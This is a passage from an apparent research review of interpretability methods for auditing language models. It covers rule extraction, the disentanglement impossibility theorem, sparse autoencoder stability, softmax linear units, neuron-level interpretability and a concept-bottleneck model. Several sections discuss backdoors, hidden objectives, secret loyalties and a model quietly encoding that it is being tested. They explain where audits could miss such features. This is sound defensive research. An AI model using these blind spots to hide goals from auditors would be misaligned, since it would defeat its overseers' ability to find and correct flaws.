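Another experiment by Gao and colleagues shows that fidelity can improve even as an explanation reflects the model less closely. They trained a small text model to predict the 16 events from the message alone, then applied the same rules to its predictions. When they also trained the text model on the classifiers' decisions, fidelity rose to 93.3%, higher than with the real events. However, the text model predicted all 16 events correctly for only 17% of messages.

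McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, made a much larger replacement in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. At every layer, they replaced the model's internal vectors for the varying parts of the input with the output of an equation. The equation combines a vector for each word or number with a vector for its role, such as "subject", and sums the results. The model then produced its answer from these substitutes. Accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences. Editing one part of the equation, for example to move an adjective from the object to the subject, changed the answer as intended 90.3% of the time. McCoy and colleagues state that they had to supply the roles by hand, that the tasks were narrow, and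 that the equation describes the structure of the representations but not how the network produces them. The original network still turns the representations into an answer, so any objective that affects this step would remain unexplained.

### When nobody has defined the behaviour

Anchoring a rule to activations can therefore make it more faithful, but how much depends on the intervention, and it works only for a behaviour that someone has already specified. MechaRule needs a success or failure label for every example, and J-Miner needs a model that chooses from fixed labels. Their vocabularies are less restrictive than RuleSHAP's eleven properties, because MechaRule uses properties proposed by a language model and J-Miner uses the classifier's own vocabulary. But both methods still choose properties by checking which ones separate the outcomes. To find a secret political loyalty this way,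 an auditor would first have to label which answers are slanted, and being able to do so would mean having already found most of the flaw.

A broader definition of the behaviour to explain might help. An auditor with an earlier version of the model could include any substantial difference between the two versions' answers, without naming the flaw. Some prompts would still have to trigger the flaw, and the method would have to separate it from harmless differences.

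MechaRule's main experiments have another drawback for finding backdoors, because they replace activations only while the model generates its answer. A model may detect a trigger earlier, while processing the prompt. In an additional test, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, replacing activations only during the answer did not reliably identify the influential ones, so the researchers had to intervene during prompt processing as well. With that change, MechaRule could help an auditor who has already collected a set of bad answers find which activations they depend on.

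## The 2019 impossibility result for unsupervised disentanglement

MechaRule and J-Miner both need someone to define the behaviour before the search starts. Disentanglement once seemed to avoid this requirement. If a network could learn from raw data to give each underlying factor its own unit, an auditor could inspect the units and find a factor nobody had thought to look for. Researchers pursued this goal between 2017 and 2019, mainly with images, until a theorem showed that it is impossible without further assumptions.

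### How β-VAE separates factors

Much of this work used simple images whose factors the researchers already knew. In the dSprites data set, for example, each image shows a white figure on a black background, and the figure varies in shape, size, rotation and position. The usual model was a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers z, and its decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from that list. For each number, or unit, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution, so every unit is a noisy channel.

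Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added a single number, β, to the VAE's objective. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate redrawing. The second penalises the encoder when its output for an image, q(z|x), differs from a fixed distribution p(z) in which all units are independent and normally distributed. A unit that ignores the image adds no penalty and carries no information. With β = 1 this is the original VAE. A larger β penalises information more heavily, so the pictures lose fine detail, but the code becomes more compact and its units are closer to independent.

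*Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) splits the average penalty into one part that pushes the units towards independence and another that reduces the information they carry about the image. Only the first part helps disentanglement, and the second blurs the pictures when β is high.

Higgins and colleagues found that, on photographs of faces, β-VAE encoded head direction in its own unit, whereas the ordinary VAE mixed it with emotion, glasses and gender. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) proposed an explanation in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*. An error in a shape's position makes more pixels wrong than an error in its rotation, so a model with little capacity should encode position first and very precisely. The VAE can only set the noise separately for each unit, so it can encode position more precisely than rotation only if the two are in different units. As its capacity grew,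 a simplified model given the true factors of dSprites did encode position first, followed by size, shape and rotation.

### The theorem and its proof

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a paper published at a conference in 2019, proved that no method of this kind can work for all data. Let z be a list of two or more independent factors with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every unit of f(z) depends on every factor:

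$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere}$$

The idea is easiest to see with two factors. Suppose that a shape's size z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate them by about 37 degrees:

$$\hat z_1 = 0.8\,z_1 - 0.6\,z_2, \qquad \hat z_2 = 0.6\,z_1 + 0.8\,z_2$$

Each new unit has a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Normal variables like these are independent when their covariance is zero, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old one. But a shape with size 1 and brightness 2 now has the code (−0.4, 2.2), and increasing only its size to 2 changes both units, giving (0.4, 2.8). A decoder can still recover the original size as 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.6 × 2.2 = 1, so it can draw the same picture from either code.

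For factors with other distributions, the proof first stretches each one until it is normal, then rotates, then undoes the stretching. If Fᵢ is the cumulative distribution function of factor i, Φ is that of the standard normal distribution, and A is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries,

$$f(u) = T^{-1}\big(A\,T(u)\big), \qquad T_i(u) = \Phi^{-1}\big(F_i(u_i)\big)$$

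There are infinitely many such matrices, and so infinitely many mixed codes.

Two different processes could produce the same distribution of images. One generates images from size and brightness. The other generates them from the two rotated factors, using a decoder that first undoes the rotation. A method trained only on images therefore cannot determine which process produced them, and any code that separates the factors of one process mixes those of the other.

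The impossibility result is consistent with the face results. The unit-by-unit noise that Burgess and colleagues describe is an inductive bias, meaning a preference for some solutions that comes from the method rather than the data. Locatello and colleagues accept that such biases can work in practice, but the bias has to match how the data was generated, and the data alone can't confirm the match.

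### Twelve thousand models

In the same paper, Locatello and colleagues tested how well the biases of existing methods worked. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. They tried six penalty strengths for each method, and trained every combination of method, data set and strength with 50 random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights. They then scored the models with six measures of disentanglement, all of which require knowing the true factors.

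The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Researchers also could not recognise the lucky runs without labels, because quantities such as reconstruction error did not reliably indicate which models had separated the factors. Good settings did not transfer well either. When the researchers chose settings by their score on one data set and reused them on the same data with a new seed and the same measure, the result matched or beat that of a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. With a different data set and a different measure, this fell to 54.9%, only slightly better than chance.

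*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, extended the experiments to over 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusions. The images were mostly toy-like, and all the methods were variants of the VAE, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models. The selection problem is more general, because anyone who can't check a code against known factors needs another reason to believe its units are the right ones.

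### What labels can and cannot fix

If a language model represented "this conversation is a test" across several coordinates instead of one, a probe trained on labelled conversations could still find its direction. But auditors can't label examples of a hidden objective that nobody has imagined. Without labels or some further assumption, they can't use the data to tell that objective's direction from one that mixes it with other factors.

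Labels also have to be good. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers whose concept labels came from other AI models, because expert labels are expensive. The automatic labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts', and a classifier could answer correctly even when its concepts were poor. Anyone who labels concepts at scale, as the developers of the language model Steerling-8B did, has to check both the labels and the concepts the model learns from them.

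### Assumptions that pick out the axes

Information weaker than labels can be enough. Locatello and colleagues suggest using data in which examples come in groups or in a meaningful order. If someone supplies pairs of pictures that share a size but differ in brightness, without saying what the shared factor is, one unit of the original code stays constant within each pair, while both units of the rotated code change. For an audit, someone still has to arrange pairs in which the relevant factor stays fixed or changes by itself, which is difficult if that factor is a secret loyalty.

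An auxiliary variable, such as the time or source of each example, can also help if the distribution of the factors changes with it. Suppose the variance of size is 4 instead of 1 in pictures from one source. In those pictures, the covariance of the rotated units is 0.48 × 4 − 0.48 × 1 = 1.44, so they are no longer independent, whereas the original factors still are. An auditor could perhaps compare training logs with deployment logs in this way, if the hidden factor varies differently in the two.

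Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on the assumption that most features are absent most of the time. A typical input might then have size 5 and brightness 0. The rotation turns this into (4, 3), which uses two units instead of one and raises the sum of absolute values from 5 to 7. The standard SAE penalises that sum, so training favours the original axes. An SAE's decoder is also linear, which rules out the bending that the proof uses for factors that aren't normally distributed. But the advantage of the original axes depends on features occurring separately. If two features nearly always appear together, a mixture of them may have just as low a penalty.

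Identifiability research studies which properties of a representation follow from the data and the training objective. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of the term. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run produces the same one, up to some simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if it also matches the true factors. Earlier work had proved statistical identifiability for the last layer before the output in language models like GPT, assuming unlimited data and perfect training. Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate version for earlier layers, with an error that depends on how much the later layers distort distances.

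These results hold only up to a linear transformation or a rotation, the same ambiguity as in the example above. Nelson and colleagues try to remove it with independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for the rotation that makes the units as independent and as far from normally distributed as possible. For two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, ICA achieved only 25% of the improvement that the best possible rotation would have given. It did much better on synthetic and staged images, where a plain autoencoder followed by ICA averaged 0.65 on a measure of how far each unit encodes only one factor, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE. However, the researchers used labels to select the best models, and their proof assumes that the factors are independent and non-normal and that the process that turns them into data doesn't stretch distances much.

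*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives conditions under which a language model's representation is linearly related to the log-probabilities of the concepts behind a text. One condition is that the text leaves almost no doubt about those concepts. A goal the model acquired in training need not be one of them, so the result gives an auditor little assurance about hidden objectives. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), by contrast, shows that two language models can give nearly the same output probabilities and still have very different representations. The guarantee for the last layer therefore doesn't automatically extend to models that only behave similarly.

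### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

If sparsity picked out one correct set of axes, two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing each feature in one SAE with its best match in another. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for the weights that detect the feature and for the weights that write it back. This test is fairly lenient because it accepts directions up to about 45 degrees apart.

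The SAEs shared only 42% of their features in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 features. When nine SAEs for Pythia-160M were compared, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched features still had convincing explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a natural unit of the model.

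*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature recurs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each token. The older type, which penalises the sum of feature strengths, had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

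Unstable features look partly like the rotation problem because their individual directions changed from run to run but together covered much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature learned in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. In GPT-2, the region is far larger than a plane. Its effective dimension was about 60% of the space available, compared with 80% for stable features, so knowing the region narrows an auditor's search only modestly.

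Removing unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions on average, and many of these features responded to fragments of words or punctuation. An auditor would take a risk by discarding them for these reasons, because a feature that detects a rare trigger would also have little effect on average, and the trigger might well be a fragment of text.

Training dozens of SAEs to measure stability takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) found that six statistics from a single run predict stability quite well. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the paper's classifier ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature lies to its neighbours in the dictionary, with crowded features recurring more often. But the classifier covers only features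 active at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about once in 13,000, which excludes the features for many rare triggers.

Stability also depends heavily on the SAE's settings. In a 70-million-parameter model, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. With 256, most features were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. This trend is expected if sparsity selects the axes, since allowing more active features weakens that constraint.

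An unstable feature can still be useful in an audit. If it leads someone to a flaw that an intervention confirms, it doesn't matter whether another SAE would have found the same direction. But it is dangerous to infer that a model is safe because one dictionary contains no suspicious feature, since another seed might have produced one.

In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) takes the seed results as a reason to build explicit concepts into language models instead of recovering them after training. This would fix the axes in advance. But Shani acknowledges that concepts imposed from outside can limit what a model discovers.

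## Softmax linear units: pushing a transformer towards one concept per neuron

A developer could fix the axes in advance without choosing the concepts, by designing a network so that each neuron tends to respond to a single concept and letting training determine what those concepts are. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried this at Anthropic on language models with up to 50 billion parameters.

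A neuron here is one unit in the middle of a feed-forward layer. It computes a number from the residual stream and passes it through an activation function, which in most designs acts on each neuron separately. This makes the rotation problem less severe for neurons. Adjusting the weights on either side can cancel a rotation of the residual stream, but rotating the neurons would change what the network computes. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The neurons' axes therefore affect what the network computes, which makes it plausible, though not certain, that concepts line up with them.

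In ordinary language models, neurons often seemed not to represent one concept each. Elhage and colleagues suspected that superposition was the cause. Later in 2022, they explained the idea more fully in a second paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*.

### Five features in two neurons

The toy model is a network that has to compress n features into a smaller number of neurons, m, and then recover them. If x lists the strengths of the features and W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, the neurons hold Wx, and the network's reconstruction is

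$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. With wᵢ for column i, the reconstruction of feature i is

$$\hat{x}_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term comes from the feature itself. The sum is interference from the other features, and it is zero for all inputs only if their directions are perpendicular to wᵢ. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, but a negative bias b followed by ReLU can remove small amounts of interference.

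Suppose there are five features, each either on (1) or off (0). Let their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart, with a squared length of 1.447, and set every bias to −0.447. If only feature 1 is on, the network computes:

| Feature | Before the bias | After the bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.447 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 (neighbours of 1) | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |
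| 3 and 4 | −1.171 | −1.618 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect, and by symmetry the same is true for any other single feature. Errors start when two features are on at once. If features 1 and 3 are on, the network outputs 0 for both and 0.447 for feature 2, which lies between them.

The alternative is to give two features a neuron each and ignore the other three, for which the network can only guess the average. If each feature is on independently with probability p, the expected squared errors, added over the five features, are:

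| p | Two features stored, three ignored | All five in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 1/10 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1/100 | 0.030 | 0.0013 |

The pentagon does better once p falls below about one quarter. A collision occurs only when two features are active at once, so its probability shrinks roughly in proportion to p², while the loss from ignoring a feature shrinks only in proportion to p.

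Trained networks showed the same pattern. Given five features of unequal importance, a network with two neurons kept only the two most important when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five in a pentagon.

Most features of language are much rarer than that. A real layer also has far more than two dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04 in size, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon, so a network can store many extra features with little interference.

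### Making neurons compete

The usual activation function in language models at the time, GeLU, computes each neuron's output from that neuron's input alone. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The sum in the softmax denominator runs over all the neurons in the layer, so large inputs suppress small ones. In a layer of eight neurons, a concept represented by one neuron might give (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and SoLU keeps that neuron at about 3.5. Spreading the concept over four neurons might give (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0), a vector of the same length, but SoLU reduces each 2 to about 0.44. This difference pushes training towards representing a concept with a single neuron.

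On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the activation function, a standard step that subtracts the average over the neurons and divides by their standard deviation. With it, every SoLU model performed about as well as an ordinary model within 5% of its size, from 10 million parameters to 50 billion. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, but showed no general trend on the seven tests.

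### How many neurons people could read

To compare readability, some of the paper's authors rated randomly chosen neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, the rater typically saw about 20 pieces of text that strongly activated it, and spent one or two minutes looking for a common theme. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The raters rated 60 neurons from each of ten models, five with SoLU and five without.

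In models with 1 to 40 layers, raters judged about 35% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons per model, that difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit shrank, but they suggested that neurons in larger models might represent more sophisticated concepts that a rater could miss in a two-minute look.

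Some of the readable neurons amounted to rules about the model's behaviour. One neuron in a one-layer model responded to base64, a way of writing data as strings of mixed letters and digits. Neurons in a one-layer model affect the output scores directly, so the researchers could calculate this neuron's effect from the weights. It raised the scores of fragments of random mixed-case text and lowered those of common English words. The rule is roughly "if the text is base64, expect more base64". In deeper models, later layers process a neuron's output further, so rules are harder to read from the weights.

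The ratings covered only strong activations. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the measure because further experiments suggested that a neuron with one meaning when highly active may have several when weakly active. They concluded that the measure is probably a poor guide for designing models whose neurons each have one meaning.

### Features hidden in weak activations

The LayerNorm that restored performance may also have reintroduced superposition. In the eight-neuron example, SoLU shrinks (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) to about a fifth of its size without changing its direction. LayerNorm's output doesn't depend on a vector's overall size, so it is (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) with or without SoLU. As long as no strong single-neuron concept is active at the same time, a concept shared among several neurons therefore reaches the next layer at full strength, even though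 a rater who looks at the neurons before LayerNorm sees only faint activity.

One researcher checked this with a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal, and he knew which examples were which, but the effect looked strong.

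Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand neurons in early layers where they had made almost no progress before. But they warned that it could give researchers a false sense of having understood every feature. Auditors have particular reason to worry about this. If a model encoded "this conversation is a test" as a faint pattern across many neurons, making other neurons easier to read would increase an auditor's confidence without revealing that pattern.

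### From SoLU to sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues had expected that preventing superposition during training would be easier than recovering the overlapping features afterwards. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, October 2023) tried recovery, using a sparse autoencoder to find features in a small one-layer model. It argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The paper also examined both weak and strong activations, correcting the main flaw in the SoLU ratings.

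The toy model's pentagon shows why this approach could work. No pair of axes separates its five features, but a dictionary of five directions describes any single feature with one entry. An SAE is trained to find such a dictionary without changing the model, so the model keeps its full ability.

### The argument that readability costs ability

*Interpretability isn't free*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the SoLU results as a hint of an unsolvable problem. The argument, based on the toy model, is that a network with more useful features than neurons, if limited to one feature per neuron, has to drop some features, add neurons or represent features where researchers aren't examining them. SoLU without LayerNorm reduced the model's performance, and adding LayerNorm restored it but may also have allowed features to stay hidden.

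This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Elhage and colleagues added LayerNorm because they thought SoLU might disturb the scale of the activations and make training harder, so part of the 30% to 50% loss may have come from poor training rather than the missing features. LayerNorm also didn't simply undo the gain in readability, since a 16-layer model with LayerNorm but no SoLU had a share of readable neurons about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models.

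Theory has since given the argument some support. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore used the toy model to study why larger language models make better predictions. For two random directions in m dimensions, the average squared cosine is 1/m, so doubling a network's width halves this measure of interference. They found that when a network stores many more features than it has dimensions, doubling its width also roughly halves its error, whether or not the features' frequencies follow a particular pattern. The open language models they examined were consistent with this. If they are right, superposition helps language models perform as well as they do, and a design that prevents it needs another way to represent the same features.

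The theory also suggests that overlap should do less harm in larger models. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) offers loosely related evidence from the 27-billion- and 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The models had to complete lists such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai," where the answer, Beijing, requires first identifying the country. In the larger model, a pair of attention heads represented the country in a form that worked across different questions. The researchers copied those heads' output from a question about a university and a calling code into one about a city and a capital. The capital of the copied country had typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands among the model's possible answers, but after the copying it was in the top ten at least 73% of the time.

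The smaller model had only a weaker and noisier version of this mechanism. It was also much less accurate at the task, so the comparison doesn't show that size alone separates concepts, and it concerns attention heads, not neurons. But it does show that a more capable model can also separate concepts more cleanly. Steerling-8B and weight-sparse transformers, which are made readable in other ways, allow us to measure more directly how much ability a model loses by being made readable.

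### The return to individual neurons

In 2026, several groups questioned whether neurons were as hard to interpret as researchers had thought. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explaining a model's computation takes no more feed-forward neurons than SAE features. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much stronger claim in October.

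In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers mistook ordinary generalisation for superposition. The most famous example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V-shaped contour. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

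Other neurons acquire related meanings as they develop. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the last stage might mistake these meanings for an arbitrary mixture. Neurons in InceptionV1's last layer did seem to have arbitrary mixtures of meanings, and almost none were readable. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that later became common, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

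Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as two separate "poles". By a preliminary estimate, about 90% of the poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These shares depend on how many of the weaker activations one examines and on what counts as one job.

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like comparison. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata later examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools and judged that about 70% had just one main meaning. Since the model was the same, the increase from 1.7% to about 70% must come from better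 tools, a different standard, or both.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with multiple meanings. You can always find some description that covers two things, so a description is more convincing if it predicts new cases.

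Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this for another Qwen model. They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A judge model then used the descriptions to predict where each neuron would be active, and was right 95% of the time. This test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text, much as in the evaluation of the GPT-2 attention rules. In a more demanding test, the agents used a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

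Tigges and colleagues also studied the weak activations in which Elhage and colleagues had suspected hidden features. They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons' influence therefore seems to come from strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. But weak activations, like unstable SAE features, could have a small average effect and still help detect a rare trigger.

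### What a neuron adds to the output

Much of the apparent confusion may come from describing neurons by the text that activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons do instead. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream:

$$\Delta h = a(x)\, w$$

where a(x) is its activation on input x and w is its output vector. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. These topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name.

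In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic reported that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. An output vector also keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

None of this rules out superposition in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a stream of 1,600 numbers, so their output vectors have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that superposition would be stronger in the stream than among neurons, because the stream has no activation function to favour particular axes.

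### If most neurons are already readable

Developers would then have less reason to force concepts into separate neurons, and the argument about the drawbacks of doing so would matter less. Auditors would also gain a stable set of units, since everyone auditing the same model has the same neurons to examine, whereas two SAEs trained with different seeds can find different features. They also wouldn't need to worry about what an SAE had failed to reconstruct.

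Even if each neuron represented one concept, auditors would still have to find the neurons that matter and work out what they do together. Nanda's example is a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Each neuron's description could be accurate and sound harmless on its own. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a plan could involve many more than two neurons. Cammarata is more hopeful about large models, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could plausibly mean. He also expects "deception" to break down into finer parts, which researchers would have to discover by studying the network.

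Comparing two versions of a model can spare an auditor the search for a prompt that triggers a backdoor. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They did this for several kinds of model organism, including ones with backdoors, and built auditing methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights. The comparison requires a copy of the model from before the flaw appeared, which doesn't exist if the flaw arose during the original training.

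## Steerling-8B: a language model trained to predict through named concepts

SoLU encouraged each neuron to represent one concept but left training to determine which. A concept bottleneck model fixes the concepts in advance. In the original design, which Koh and colleagues published in 2020, one network scores an input x on a fixed list of human concepts c, and a second network predicts the answer y from those scores alone:

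$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y$$

A bird classifier might score concepts such as "red wings" and "hooked beak" before it predicts a species. Training it requires labels for both the concepts and the species. If the classifier gets a species wrong, a person can look for the concept it scored incorrectly, correct the score and see whether the prediction changes.

Language is harder to handle this way, because no list of concepts determines the next word. Later generative models added unnamed units to carry whatever the named concepts miss. Guide Labs used this approach to train Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The company's August report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), is the strongest current case for enforced disentanglement.

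### A library of 33,732 concepts

Ordinary text has no concept labels, so Guide Labs had to make them. Its system, Atlas, split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. The language model Mistral Small tagged each passage with words and phrases, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Atlas grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. Mistral Small named the rest, and Atlas merged near-duplicates.

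The final library has 33,732 concepts. About 33,600 describe content, roughly 80 describe tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups, and 8 are what Madsen and colleagues call alignment-relevant. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

The names did fairly well in a small human study. Nine people saw only the words most typical of each of 100 sampled concepts, and in 55% of their responses they said the words formed a recognisable concept. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of these concepts without knowing the source of each name. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for the names of closely related concepts.

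The labels on individual passages are less reliable. Mistral Small rated the smaller model's labels on new text at 2.94 out of 5 for relevance, where 3 means "moderately present". People who rated samples from earlier stages gave slightly higher scores. But Mistral Small also wrote the tags, named the clusters and did most of the judging, so these tests could easily miss errors that it doesn't recognize.

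### How a score becomes a sum of concepts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens that start out blank, and it can fill in the blanks in any order. The concept module doesn't depend on this design, and Madsen and colleagues also tested it on ordinary next-token models.

The module sits between the last transformer layer and the step that scores the vocabulary. It splits the final state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers, into three parts:

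$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

Each named concept i has a learned vector Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1, which the module computes from h. The unnamed channel û works the same way, but its 101,196 concepts have no labels. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each token position. The residual, ε, is whatever the two channels do not capture.

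The score of a token y is the dot product of h with that token's output vector, W_y. The score therefore splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}(y) = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Suppose h has only two numbers, (2.5, 1.2), and the output vector for "guilty" is (2, 1). The score is 2.5 × 2 + 1.2 × 1 = 6.2. The module might divide it like this:

| Part | Activation | Concept vector | Part of h | Part of the score |
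|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named: "criminal trials" | 0.9 | (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.9) | 4.5 |
| Named: "formal tone" | 0.5 | (0, −1) | (0, −0.5) | −0.5 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.5 | (1, 2) | (0.5, 1.0) | 2.0 |
| Residual | | | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 |
| Total | | | (2.5, 1.2) | 6.2 |

Setting "criminal trials" to zero and leaving the other rows alone lowers the score by exactly 4.5. A probe offers no such guarantee.

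However, the sum would be exact even if the activations were wrong. If the module had given "criminal trials" an activation of 0.1, that row would contribute 0.5, the residual would rise to 4.2, and the total would still be 6.2. The pseudonymous forum post *simulus shortform* raises the concern that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The exact sum doesn't rule this out, since a large enough residual could make up for meaningless concepts.

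Training therefore has to make the concepts accurate and the residual small. The labels apply to whole passages, so the module combines a concept's activations at the passage's tokens into the probability that it appears at least once:

$$P(\text{concept in passage}) = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

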